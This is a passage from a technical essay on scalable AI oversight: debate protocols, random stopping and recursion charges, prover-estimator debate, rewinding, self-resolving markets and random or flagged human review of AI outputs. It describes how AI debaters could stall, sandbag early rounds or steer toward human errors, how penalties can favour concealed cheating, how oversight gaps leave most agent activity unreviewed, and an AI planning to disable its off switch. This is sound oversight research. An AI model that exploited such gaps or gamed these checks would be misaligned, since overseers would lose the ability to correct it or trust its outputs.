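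Chandrasekhar and Xandri find a similar weakness in the common practice of paying players for all rounds, which reproduces the intended game only if players are indifferent to risk. An AI system trained to maximize its average reward fits this assumption better than a person does, if training does not clip or rescale the rewards.

The stopping round also has to stay secret. If Alice knew that the debate would end in round 4, her pay with a fair coin would be

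$$Z = 8J_4 - 4J_3 - 2J_2 - J_1 .$$

A debater who knew that the number of rounds, $N$, was four would want to look as bad as possible for three rounds and then recover in the fourth. When $N$ is hidden, each round's score has an average weight of zero, and only the limit of the scores counts. Even a partial clue about $N$, such as how much computing time remains, could bring back the incentive to do badly at first. A fixed maximum length creates a related problem, because debaters know that the score in the last permitted round is the one that counts on average.

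### Charging for each recursion

Under the reweighted rule, a debater gains nothing by delaying a refutation that eventually arrives, but receives the full score if the refutation never comes. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with another claim, supports that with another, and so on, while the judge's score stays at 0.80. Because the score never changes, she receives 0.80 no matter when the debate stops. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that if a dishonest debater can argue forever, a human judge cannot distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

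In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had already worried that a dishonest debater might delay a debate or force a draw. Their rules at the time set a maximum depth. In each round, the debaters made several claims and objected to their opponent's claims, and the next round examined one disputed objection. The winner of the last round won the debate.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a debater who returns to the same question whenever it is their turn to choose the topic. Such a debate might never reach a claim that the judge can evaluate. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up the points. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses the next topic, and if both are, one is chosen at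 random to do so.

Suppose each charge deducts 0.05 points and a debater can gain at most 1 point by winning. After 20 charges, the debater cannot make a net gain, so an endless argument doesn't benefit them even if nobody can say exactly where it goes wrong.

In an online discussion of the charge, a sceptic objected that it might punish the wrong person. If Alice's argument is circular, Bob would apparently have to pay to trace the circle and expose it. A defender replied that the judge should not trust a claim unless both debaters accept it. Bob can offer a different answer and decline to pay. Alice then has to pay to support her claim, and she loses if she never reaches something the judge can accept.

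The sceptic then asked what happens if neither side pays the charge. The defender said that the judge should ignore claims supported only by circular or infinite arguments. Such a claim would lose to one with a finite argument and draw with one that had no support. The charge can therefore stop Alice from benefiting from an infinite argument, but if Bob has no finite argument either, the judge still does not know who is right.

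The size of the charge also matters. At 0.05 points per level, an honest debater who was charged for 30 levels would lose 1.5 points to win at most 1. A lower charge would allow longer honest arguments but also let dishonest debaters stall longer. Setting the charge, like setting the continuation probability under final-score payment, requires some idea of how long a good argument should take.

If a designer combined the charge with the reweighted rule, they would need to weight the charge like the changes in score, dividing it by the probability of reaching the round, to preserve the intended trade-off. With a fair coin, Alice's possible gain in round 11 is 1,024 times what it would be in the infinite debate, so an unweighted charge of 0.05 would hardly affect her choice. This adjustment is also a new derivation.

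Random stopping does not help when a flaw exists but neither debater can find it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number whose prime factors nobody knows. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some chosen size and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot tell which one to challenge.

If a flaw lies behind ten such choices, each between two equally likely branches, a guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. With a penalty of 0.05 per choice, the honest debater loses half a point on each attempt and would do better not to try. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying, and had no solution. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later proposed a different protocol to address the problem.

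## Do existing debate protocols need an infinite tower?

Debate protocols with formal proofs do not need an infinite tower. They assume that the disputed argument has a known, finite number of steps, and the debaters follow one path through it to a claim that the judge can check directly. Randomized truncation therefore has no error from early stopping to remove.

### Halving a disputed computation

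*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats an argument as a computation that a person could in principle follow from beginning to end. Its example is a long legal contract written by an AI model. Every passage matters because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but it is impractical for people to read every draft the model produces in training. Most steps of the computation are mechanical, and some require a human judgment.

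Suppose that the computation has $T$ steps and Alice claims that it ends in "yes". The simplest protocol works like this:

1. Alice states what the computation's memory contains at the halfway point.
2. Bob chooses the half that he thinks contains a mistake.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until a single step is left.
4. The judge checks that step, consulting a person if the step calls for a human judgment.

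As in the earlier prime-counting debate, a false result means that at least one half contains a mistake. Bob can run the computation himself, so he knows which half to choose. A computation of about a million steps takes 20 halvings.

The name "doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts efficiently. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to $T \log T$, which is not much more than running the computation once. The judge's work grows in proportion to $S \log T$, where $S$ is the amount of memory the computation uses, and the number of human judgments is constant. In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps, but here the honest debater always wins with work on the order of $T \log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

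If the judge and debaters can question separate copies of each AI system, the midpoints are unnecessary. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge must read in this kind of debate. It represents the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its claimed output and its two inputs. This comes to 23 bits for a million gates and 43 bits for a trillion.

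No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must therefore read about 20 bits. Choosing at random what to read could reduce this by at most about three bits.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the debate's length in advance. It is an open problem how many bits a judge would need with weaker debaters or with questions about human values.

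### When human judgments are random

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the main protocol in the 2023 paper treats each human judgment as "yes" with some probability. Alice states this probability at each step. She and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer the computation uses, so neither debater can control the outcome. Bob can stop the debate at any step by disputing Alice's probability. The judge then samples that judgment many times and rules against Alice if the observed frequency is too far from the probability she stated.

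One of the paper's examples is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. At one point Alice leaves out a study and states that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

The judge cannot detect very small misstatements, and a dishonest Alice could make one at every step. The proof therefore needs a smoothness condition. If every human probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability that the whole computation outputs "yes" must change by less than $K\delta$, for some constant $K$. The number of human judgments grows in proportion to $K^2$, so the protocol saves effort only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$.

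The value of $K$ depends on how the computation combines the judgments. With 1,001 independent judgments:

| Rule | Approximate $K$ |
|---|---|
| use one judgment, chosen at random | 1 |
| take the majority, when each judgment is "yes" with probability 2/3 | 5 |
| take the majority, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely | 25 |
| require every judgment to be "yes", when each is almost certain to be | 1,000 |

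In the third row, $K^2$ is about 640 and grows in proportion to the number of judgments, so the protocol saves nothing. Even when $K$ is 1, the constants in the paper's proof require tens of millions of samples of the disputed judgment. A more careful analysis could probably reduce that number a lot.

The condition resembles the one for combining several helpers' scores, where smooth rules kept small errors small and thresholds did not. It is also closely related to contraction. In a chain where each overseer passes on at most a fraction $c$ of any change in the helper's probability, and every level adds its own misstatement of up to $\delta$, the total error at the top is at most

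$$\delta\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-c} .$$

With $c = 0.9$, a $K$ of about 10 is therefore enough for a chain of any length. This comparison is a new derivation. The debaters still have to work through every step, so the chain must be finite.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that the judge's tolerance for small misstatements also lets a debater convey information unrelated to the question while still winning with a correct answer. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge can limit this by checking for persistent deviations across several rounds, but that takes more work.

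### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out the whole argument is often impossible. If an argument is a tree six levels deep and every claim rests on ten subclaims, it has a million claims at the bottom. Li, Xun and colleagues point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for such a tree, but the debaters' work would grow with the size of the tree.

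Recursive debate is meant to avoid this by exploring only one path, but that requires Bob to know which subclaim is false. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are.

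The factoring example in the previous section has this structure. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors, so Bob can know that Alice is wrong without knowing which of her claims is false.

If Bob chooses a subclaim at random at each of $d$ levels, with $q$ subclaims to choose from each time and only one path leading to the flaw, he finds it with probability $1/q^d$. With ten subclaims and six levels, that is one debate in a million. Counting each discovery $q^d$ times would make the estimated number of flaws right on average, but would not solve the problem, because the estimate's variance would be $q^d - 1$.

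The judge also cannot reject every long argument whose correctness the debaters dispute, because a dishonest opponent can claim that a long, honest argument contains a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument is flawed, almost every step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. In each round:

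1. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right. Her reward depends on how well this matches what his new probabilities imply.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge compares Bob's probability with a human judgment.

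Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she divides that subclaim into ten more in the same way, he gives each a 1% chance of being false and is off by 0.01. Alice knows her argument is flawed, but she cannot point to a badly wrong probability, so she earns almost nothing.

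Bob could abuse this by giving a true claim a very low probability and then justifying it by being slightly too doubtful about every subclaim. To prevent this, Alice's argument has to be $\rho$-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The rewards also grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so that an honest Alice gains more when she finally exposes Bob than she lost earlier.

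A claim that most studies support a drug has $\rho = 4$ if two thirds of the studies support it. If a conclusion needs all $q$ of its subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is $q$, because one mistake in a random place is enough to overturn it.

An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and give a stable argument has an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. A dishonest Alice can gain only a small amount, which Bob can reduce by using more computation. The difference can be hard to detect in training because the guaranteed reward is small. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, it is 1/4,096. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to $\rho^d$, which is still far smaller than $q^d$ when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$.

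The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for $q = 10$ subclaims.

The original main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using each subclaim's conditional probability given the ones before it. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability.

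Beth Barnes, whose work with Christiano had drawn attention to obfuscated arguments, praised the mathematics in a comment on the 2025 announcement. But she did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. She argued that a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty is doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile. She said the protocol did not solve the examples that originally illustrated the problem, and that it excluded arguments in which every step has to be correct.

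Barnes was commenting on the earlier definition of stability, but her objection still applies to the corrected one. If every subclaim must be true, $\rho$ equals $q$ and the advantage over choosing at random disappears. Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, agreed with her comment.

How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, using a majority-vote construction that goes back to von Neumann. The judge would then need a way to tell whether the evidence is independent. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile, but a computer can check them, so the revised paper suggests leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and debating the rest.

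### Choosing subclaims by their importance

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob does choose at random. Suppose a conclusion holds if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support it. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of exposing her, even if he doesn't know which papers those are.

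If Alice instead claims that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single bad paper overturns it, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses immediately.

For other rules, Bob solves a small optimization problem to find the best probability of choosing each subclaim. These probabilities give him at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim whenever Alice's conclusion is false. Here $\rho$ is the fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability constant in prover-estimator debate.

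Over $d$ levels, Bob exposes a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to expose a false claim with 99% probability. A full five-level tree with 99 subclaims per claim would have about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

This guarantee is stronger than prover-estimator debate's because it applies to every question, not just on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

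Li and colleagues also prove that the number of queries is close to the minimum. If every step of the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, finding a flaw reliably takes a number of queries proportional to $\rho^d$. This count includes Bob's predictions of human judgments as well as the judge's questions. The proof treats human judgment as a black box that can only be queried. Some results in complexity theory get around such limits by examining how the box works, but doing so here would require something like the source code of human judgment.

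### Questioning one AI system from a saved state

All of these debates assume that one debater argues for the right answer. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, remove this assumption with a single AI system that the overseer can return to an earlier state.

The AI system carries out the computation and fixes all of its working, including its answer for every human judgment involved. It encodes this working so that the overseer can check it for consistency by reading only a few parts. The overseer then picks some of the judgments at random and compares them with real human judgments. Before each question, the overseer restores the system to the state it was in when it fixed its answers, so it has no memory of earlier questions and cannot adjust its answers to fit them. A system that could store information outside the restored state would break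 this guarantee.

The method works only if the computation is robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments does not change the result. To support a false result, the system must then get more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments wrong. The chance that $t$ random checks all miss the errors is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.31$, 77 checks reduce this to less than one in two trillion.

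Guan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They replaced human judgment with a small classifier that received only six pixels of an image and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit.

| Classifier answers in the full computation | Answers the overseer checked | Overseer's time compared with running the computation |
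|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| about 1 million | 76 | 3.97 times as long |
| about 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

For the larger computations, the AI system took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. The direct computation was unusually fast because it looked up each classifier answer in a table. With slow human judgments, the overseer's advantage would appear much sooner.

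The test shows that the number of checks can stay constant as the computation grows, but it does not show that the protocol was needed. For a simple majority vote, the overseer could have estimated the result alone by sampling about 80 answers. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also selected images for which the vote was robust. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, which did not happen here.

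In a second experiment, they adapted an existing cryptographic proof system to use rewinding. The adapted system produced proofs 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, but the computation involved no judgments.

### When nobody knows how deep the argument goes

Ending a debate with a real check solves one problem that adding levels to the tower could not. In the tower that answered 150 for 100 + 100, the bottom overseer guessed and every overseer above repeated the guess. A debater who claimed 150 would eventually have to defend a sum in front of the judge, and would lose if the judge could do the addition.

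But someone has to decide when that check takes place. Alice could name the depth before the debate starts, and lose if the judge still cannot check the claim at that depth. A dishonest Alice would name a large number, because the chance of exposing her shrinks with every level. In the protocol of Li and colleagues with $\rho = 4$, naming ten levels instead of five would raise the number of debates needed from about 4,700 to about 4.8 million. The judge's budget therefore limits the depth, and an honest Alice loses if her claim needs a longer argument.

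Stopping these debates at random would make them worse. If a fair coin flip decided whether to continue to each further level, the guaranteed chance of exposing a flaw at level five would fall from 1/1,024 to 1/32,768, while the average debate would still be about a fifth as long. Reweighting would correct the average, but the rare discoveries would then count 32 times as much, which would increase the variance.

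Randomized truncation suits arguments whose deeper levels matter less and less, as in a contraction. The debate protocols handle arguments in which a mistake at the bottom can reverse the answer at the top, but the resources they need grow exponentially with depth. Neither method works for an argument that has no known depth and whose deepest levels can still reverse the answer.

In an intermediate case, the sensitivities approach 1 so quickly that their product stays finite, and Bob's chance of exposing a flaw stays above some fixed number at every depth. For example, a claim that rests on a single subclaim has $\rho = 1$, so adding such a level does not reduce his chance. These conclusions about unknown depth are new derivations, and a designer would still need evidence about levels that nobody has examined.

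### When the final judgment needs judging

The proofs define the right answer as the one that follows from the human judgments. If those judgments are wrong, a protocol can work perfectly and still reward a false answer. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate allows human answers to be random, but leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

In the comments on the prover-estimator announcement, Charlie Steiner asked about people who rate every negative-sounding claim as improbable. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to evaluate a huge computation made of human judgments, so one has to ask first whether the full computation would be safe, given the mistakes people make, and then whether training with debate produces the same result. A systematic bias can make the full computation itself unsafe. Irving thought some protocols might tolerate certain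 kinds of systematic error, and called this a big issue.

Robust computations offer some protection against human error, because the result is the same as with perfect judges if people are wrong about fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments. But this fraction has to be larger than the human error rate. The digit experiment could tolerate errors in about 31% of judgments, whereas the committees of raters studied by Shi and colleagues were wrong on more than 37% of their questions. Errors can also be concentrated in the judgments that matter most, and an AI system trained to win would have a reason to steer the argument toward those errors.

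A designer could add a second judge to review the first, or hold a new debate about whether the first judgment was right. The review would end in another judgment that someone could question, which brings back the original regress. Pursuing it would at least take less work, because an overseer who has to check 80 judgments instead of 67 million can spend much longer on each one and ask for several opinions. The AI systems would then have to predict these more careful judgments, and someone would still have to decide how much care is enough.

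## Which oversight proposals already stop or check at random?

Several published designs randomize when oversight ends or which cases get a resource-intensive check. None estimates the limit answer of an infinite tower. Some weight results by dividing them by a probability, as randomized truncation does, and others use no weights.

### Markets that end at random

If people can question any final judgment, one option is to do without one. A prediction market normally pays forecasters according to what happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market for questions that nobody will settle, such as whether a policy had a particular effect. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier reports, has some private evidence, and reports a probability once. After every report the market ends with probability $\alpha$,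 and the last report is used in place of the actual outcome.

Suppose a forecaster moves the market's probability from $q$ to $q'$ and the last report is $r$. The forecaster then earns

$$r \log\frac{q'}{q} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-q'}{1-q} .$$

A forecaster who moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.25 if the last report is 0.9 and loses 0.26 if the last report is 0.3. The last $k$ forecasters get a flat fee instead.

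A forecaster maximizes expected pay by reporting the average value they expect the last report to have. If everyone else is honest, that value is the forecaster's own belief, because a rational person who expected later evidence to raise their estimate would already have raised it. The forecaster may still be tempted to exaggerate to pull the last report in the same direction, so the last report has to come at least $k$ steps later. The effect of an exaggeration shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\delta)^k$, where $\delta$ is above zero if everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative.

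The necessary $k$ depends on the evidence. If each forecaster has a single clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, the paper's formula gives $k = 6$. In another case, a clue can be strongly for, weakly for, weakly against or strongly against. These occur with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% if the answer is yes, and in the reverse order if it is no. Then $k$ is 53, because passing off a weak clue as a strong one is a small lie, which is harder to deter. To score about 20 forecasters on average with $k = 6$, the organizer would set $\alpha = 1/26$, and each forecaster would have about a 21% chance of getting the flat fee.

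Because the ending is random, the forecasters don't know who will get that fee. If they knew the length, the last six would have no financial reason to be careful, and the organizer would be scoring everyone else against careless reports. Srinivasan and colleagues mention another solution, putting $k$ trusted forecasters at the end.

The market needs no reweighting. The Russian roulette estimator needs weights because the increments a run misses may not average zero, but among honest, rational forecasters, every future change in the market averages zero, given what is already known. The last report can therefore be far from where an endless market would settle and still be a fair target for scoring. The market also doesn't favour claims that look good early, as a debate does if it awards the score at a random ending, because each forecaster reports only once and at least $k$ others must follow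 before the score counts.

The proof assumes that the forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same prior, and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. Six copies of one AI model that read the same misleading document would violate the last assumption. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered using these markets to judge whether one claim is relevant to another. They concluded that honesty requires the shared prior, though the markets might still be useful without it.

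Honesty is also only one of the equilibria. In another, everyone repeats the previous report and scores zero, which is less than honest forecasters earn. In a third, everyone swaps "yes" and "no". If the market starts at 50%, this earns exactly as much as honesty, because the organizer only compares reports with other reports. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work.

### Asking a person about a few cases

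The other designs assume that a trustworthy judgment exists but is impractical to obtain every time. In Christiano's version, described in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an AI system that needs human feedback flips a biased coin and consults a person with a small probability, such as 0.001%. Whether or not it consults the person, the system predicts what they would say and acts on the prediction. A system that made ten million decisions a day would consult the person about 100 times a day. The person could spend hours on each answer, because it can arrive long after the decision.

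Only the choice of cases is random here, and nothing is reweighted. The real answers train the predictor. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that if the system cannot predict which decisions a person will label, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the unlabelled ones, so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases must also behave well on the rest.

This is a guarantee about typical behaviour. If one decision in a million is disastrous, a coin with a 0.001% chance of selecting each decision will select a disastrous one about once in 100 billion decisions. At ten million decisions a day, that is about once every 27 years. Christiano also notes that the predictor is a new point of failure, and that the coin doesn't protect against a system with a motive to cut people out. If the predictor is very good, most of the remaining failures are ones that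 a person in the loop would also have allowed.

The randomness should come from outside the AI system. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) finds that the inputs agents receive can undermine their random choices. In one test, AI agents had to send about 1% or 0.5% of customer requests to human review, at random and regardless of content. One version of the test supplied a random number with each request.

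AI companies already review a similarly small share of activity, but they don't choose it at random. Based on OpenAI's reporting, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that 0.001% to 0.01% of the company's internal coding agents' work went on to further review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, or at most about 0.0001% of all AI agent activity.

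Flags are a sensible way to look for rare misbehaviour, because a random sample of 50 transcripts would miss a problem affecting 1% of transcripts about 60% of the time. But under this system humans never review unflagged transcripts, and reweighting the reviewed ones cannot correct for that omission.

Prediction-augmented evaluation applies Christiano's idea to human forecasters. Suppose one trusted reviewer has far too many research papers to score. Forecasters spend a month predicting the reviewer's scores for 100 papers, and the reviewer then scores ten of them, chosen at random. The reviewer can spend 40 hours on each of the ten instead of four hours on each of the 100. The forecasters' pay depends on their accuracy for those ten, so they have a reason to predict all 100 carefully.

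The reviewer could instead pick the most doubtful predictions. That might find more mistakes, but forecasters would then concentrate on the papers they expected the reviewer to pick. An intermediate option is to give important papers a higher chance of review. If the payment is the same for every reviewed paper, improving a prediction earns a forecaster five times as much on average at a 50% chance of review as at a 10% chance. The organizer may want that. If not, dividing each payment by the paper's chance of review makes all papers count equally.

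### Penalties that grow as detection gets rarer

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes deterring forbidden actions by dividing the penalty by the probability of catching them. It quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must be larger if it is less certain. In the main example, an AI system writes an essay using a library, and the overseer has time to check only a few of the books for plagiarism. If the overseer catches plagiarism with probability $p$, the penalty is $c/p$, so the expected penalty is $c$ however small $p$ is. A system that understands this rule will not knowingly plagiarize if $c$ is more than it could gain.

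The variance of the penalty for a forbidden action is

$$\frac{c^2(1-p)}{p} .$$

Suppose that $c = 1$, that the library has 1,000 books, and that the essay copies one of them. Checking 100 random books gives $p = 0.1$, and checking one gives $p = 0.001$:

| Detection probability | Penalty if caught | Variance | Violations needed for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance that 100 violations all go unpunished |
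|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 900 | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 99,900 | 90% |

Saunders assumes that the system can correctly model the reward rule. At $p = 0.001$, a system that learns only by trial and error would plagiarize an average of about 1,000 times before its first penalty. If the training method also clipped every penalty at 10, the expected penalty would fall from 1 to 0.01, and plagiarism would probably increase the system's expected reward.

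He also describes how the rule distorts incentives when the system is unsure whether an action is forbidden. Suppose the overseer checks one book and the penalty is fixed at 1,000. An essay that accidentally resembles one book then loses 1 point on average, and one that resembles 20 loses 20. If an essay on Shakespeare has a 10% chance of resembling 20 books, and an essay on an obscure blog post has a 10% chance of resembling one, the expected losses are 2 and 0.1. The system will write about the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be worth one point more.

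A second distortion is that the system prefers actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. It still has no incentive to commit known violations, but this preference makes the overseer's job harder. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models a related problem in training, where penalties can favour concealed cheating over open cheating. In that model, the ratio of concealed to open cheating changes exponentially after a penalty, so making concealment ten times rarer at the start delays the problem by only a fixed amount of time.

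Saunders would prefer a system that minimizes the probability of doing something forbidden. Dividing the penalty for each action by the true probability of detecting it would achieve this, since an essay that resembled 20 books would then have the same expected penalty as one that resembled a single book. He concedes that nobody would know this probability. A lower bound on it is enough to deter known violations, but removes only part of the distortion.

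He also sketches a version in which the overseer shuts the system down at a random time, inspects its memory, and penalizes it if it was planning to disable its off switch or hide information. The system has to be transparent at the start, and any attempt to become less transparent has to be detectable. The weights grow as they do in Russian roulette. If the chance of shutdown is 1% in each hour, the chance that it comes in hour 500 is about 1 in 15,000, so a plan that would be visible only in that hour needs a penalty about 15,000 times its intended size.

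### Random review of unflagged answers

In the review protocol that Agarwal and colleagues propose, one AI model, the solver, submits an answer and a second, the auditor, decides whether to flag it. Every flagged answer goes to an expensive judge, which could be a person or a debate. Each unflagged answer goes to the judge with probability $\rho$. The random draw is made after the auditor has decided and is hidden from both models.

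The protocol includes random review because an auditor can lose its incentive to look for errors. In one of their training runs with a fixed set of rewards, the solver improved until flags seldom earned the auditor anything. Partway through the run, the auditor was declining to flag 99.7% of the time and missing most of the solver's remaining errors. Random review lets the trainer penalize the auditor for errors it failed to flag. Their experiments used programming tasks with automatic tests and did not try the protocol.

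Random review guarantees that every wrong answer has at least a probability $\rho$ of reaching the judge. It does not guarantee that honesty pays. Let $R$ be the difference in the solver's reward between passing and failing a review, and let $\Omega$ be what the solver gains from misbehaving. Let $q_w$ and $q_r$ be the probabilities that wrong and right answers reach the judge, and let $t$ and $f$ be the probabilities that the judge then condemns them. If the solver's answers turn out as it intends, misbehaviour doesn't pay when

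$$R\,(q_w t - q_r f) > \Omega .$$

For example, let $\rho$ be 5%, and suppose the judge condemns 80% of the wrong answers it sees and 20% of the right ones:

| Auditor's behaviour | Wrong answers judged | Right answers judged | $R$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| flags 60% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 62% | 14.5% | $2.1\,\Omega$ |
| never flags | 5% | 5% | $33\,\Omega$ |
| flags 5% of wrong and 40% of right answers | 9.75% | 43% | no value works |

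In the last row, the auditor is so misleading that right answers fail more often than wrong ones, and a larger penalty makes this worse.

To estimate the average quality of the answers, Agarwal and colleagues divide each judged answer's value by its probability of reaching the judge. Given an answer and its flag, whether it reaches the judge does not depend on the verdict, so the result is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average verdict, though not of the answers' true quality. With $\rho$ at 5%, each unflagged answer that reaches the judge counts 20 times. Even if every unflagged answer had a value of exactly 1, each would enter the average as either 0 or 20, with a variance of 19.

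### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert labels

Most of that variance disappears if the estimator weights only the judge's surprises. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that does this. In the form used by Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, a cheap AI judge gives every case a score $G$, and an expert gives a score $H$ with probability $\pi$. The estimate for each case is

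$$Z = G + \frac{\xi}{\pi}\,(H - G),$$

where $\xi$ is 1 if the expert looked at the case and 0 otherwise. Like the human audits of AI scores mentioned earlier, this is a Russian roulette estimator with a single increment: $Y_0 = G$, $\Delta_1 = H - G$ and $P(N \ge 1) = \pi$.

For a given case, the average of $Z$ is $H$ and its variance is $(H-G)^2(1-\pi)/\pi$. Adding the variation between cases gives

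$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}(H) + \left(\frac{1}{\pi} - 1\right) E\big[(H-G)^2\big] .$$

The first term is the variance of an expert's score for a random case, and the second is the variance added by asking the expert only sometimes.

Let $M$ be the average of $(H-G)^2$, and let $c_g$ and $c_h$ be the costs of the AI judge and the expert. The most efficient constant probability is

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{M}{\mathrm{Var}(H) - M}} .$$

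Suppose half the answers are good, the AI judge gives a wrong yes/no verdict on 5% of all answers, and an expert costs 100 times as much as the judge. Then $\mathrm{Var}(H)$ is 0.25, $M$ is 0.05, and the expert should score one answer in 20. Reaching a given precision costs 29% as much as using the expert alone. If $M$ is above about 99% of $\mathrm{Var}(H)$, the AI judge is no help and the expert should score everything.

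Angelopoulos and colleagues also let $\pi$ vary from case to case. Ideally, $\pi$ is proportional to the judge's typical error on similar cases, and the most uncertain cases always go to the expert. This helps most when some cases are much harder than others, but someone has to estimate where the judge is likely to be wrong. A poor estimate makes the method less efficient but doesn't introduce bias, as long as every case has some chance of review.

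Single estimates can still be far out of range. With a review probability of 5%, if the AI judge scores an answer 0.9 and the expert scores it 0, the estimate is −17.1.

### How much expert work this saves

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the variance formula to calculate how many human reviews a study needs. The number depends on $R^2$, the share of the variation in human scores that the AI scores predict. A study that would need 200 human reviews without an AI judge needs 65 with 2,000 AI ratings and an $R^2$ of 0.7. More AI ratings can't reduce the number below $1 - R^2$ times the original, which is 60 here, because human reviews are still needed to estimate the 30% of the variation that the AI judge can't predict.

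Sending more human reviews to the topics the AI judge handles badly saves a little more. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has an $R^2$ of 0.8 on half of 1,000 cases and 0.3 on the other half. The best split uses 94 human reviews, versus about 101 at a uniform rate. The largest saving from such a split in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that using an AI judge alongside human labels becomes worthwhile when the squared correlation between human and AI scores reaches about 0.4. At that point, the judge helps roughly as much as 50% more human labels would.

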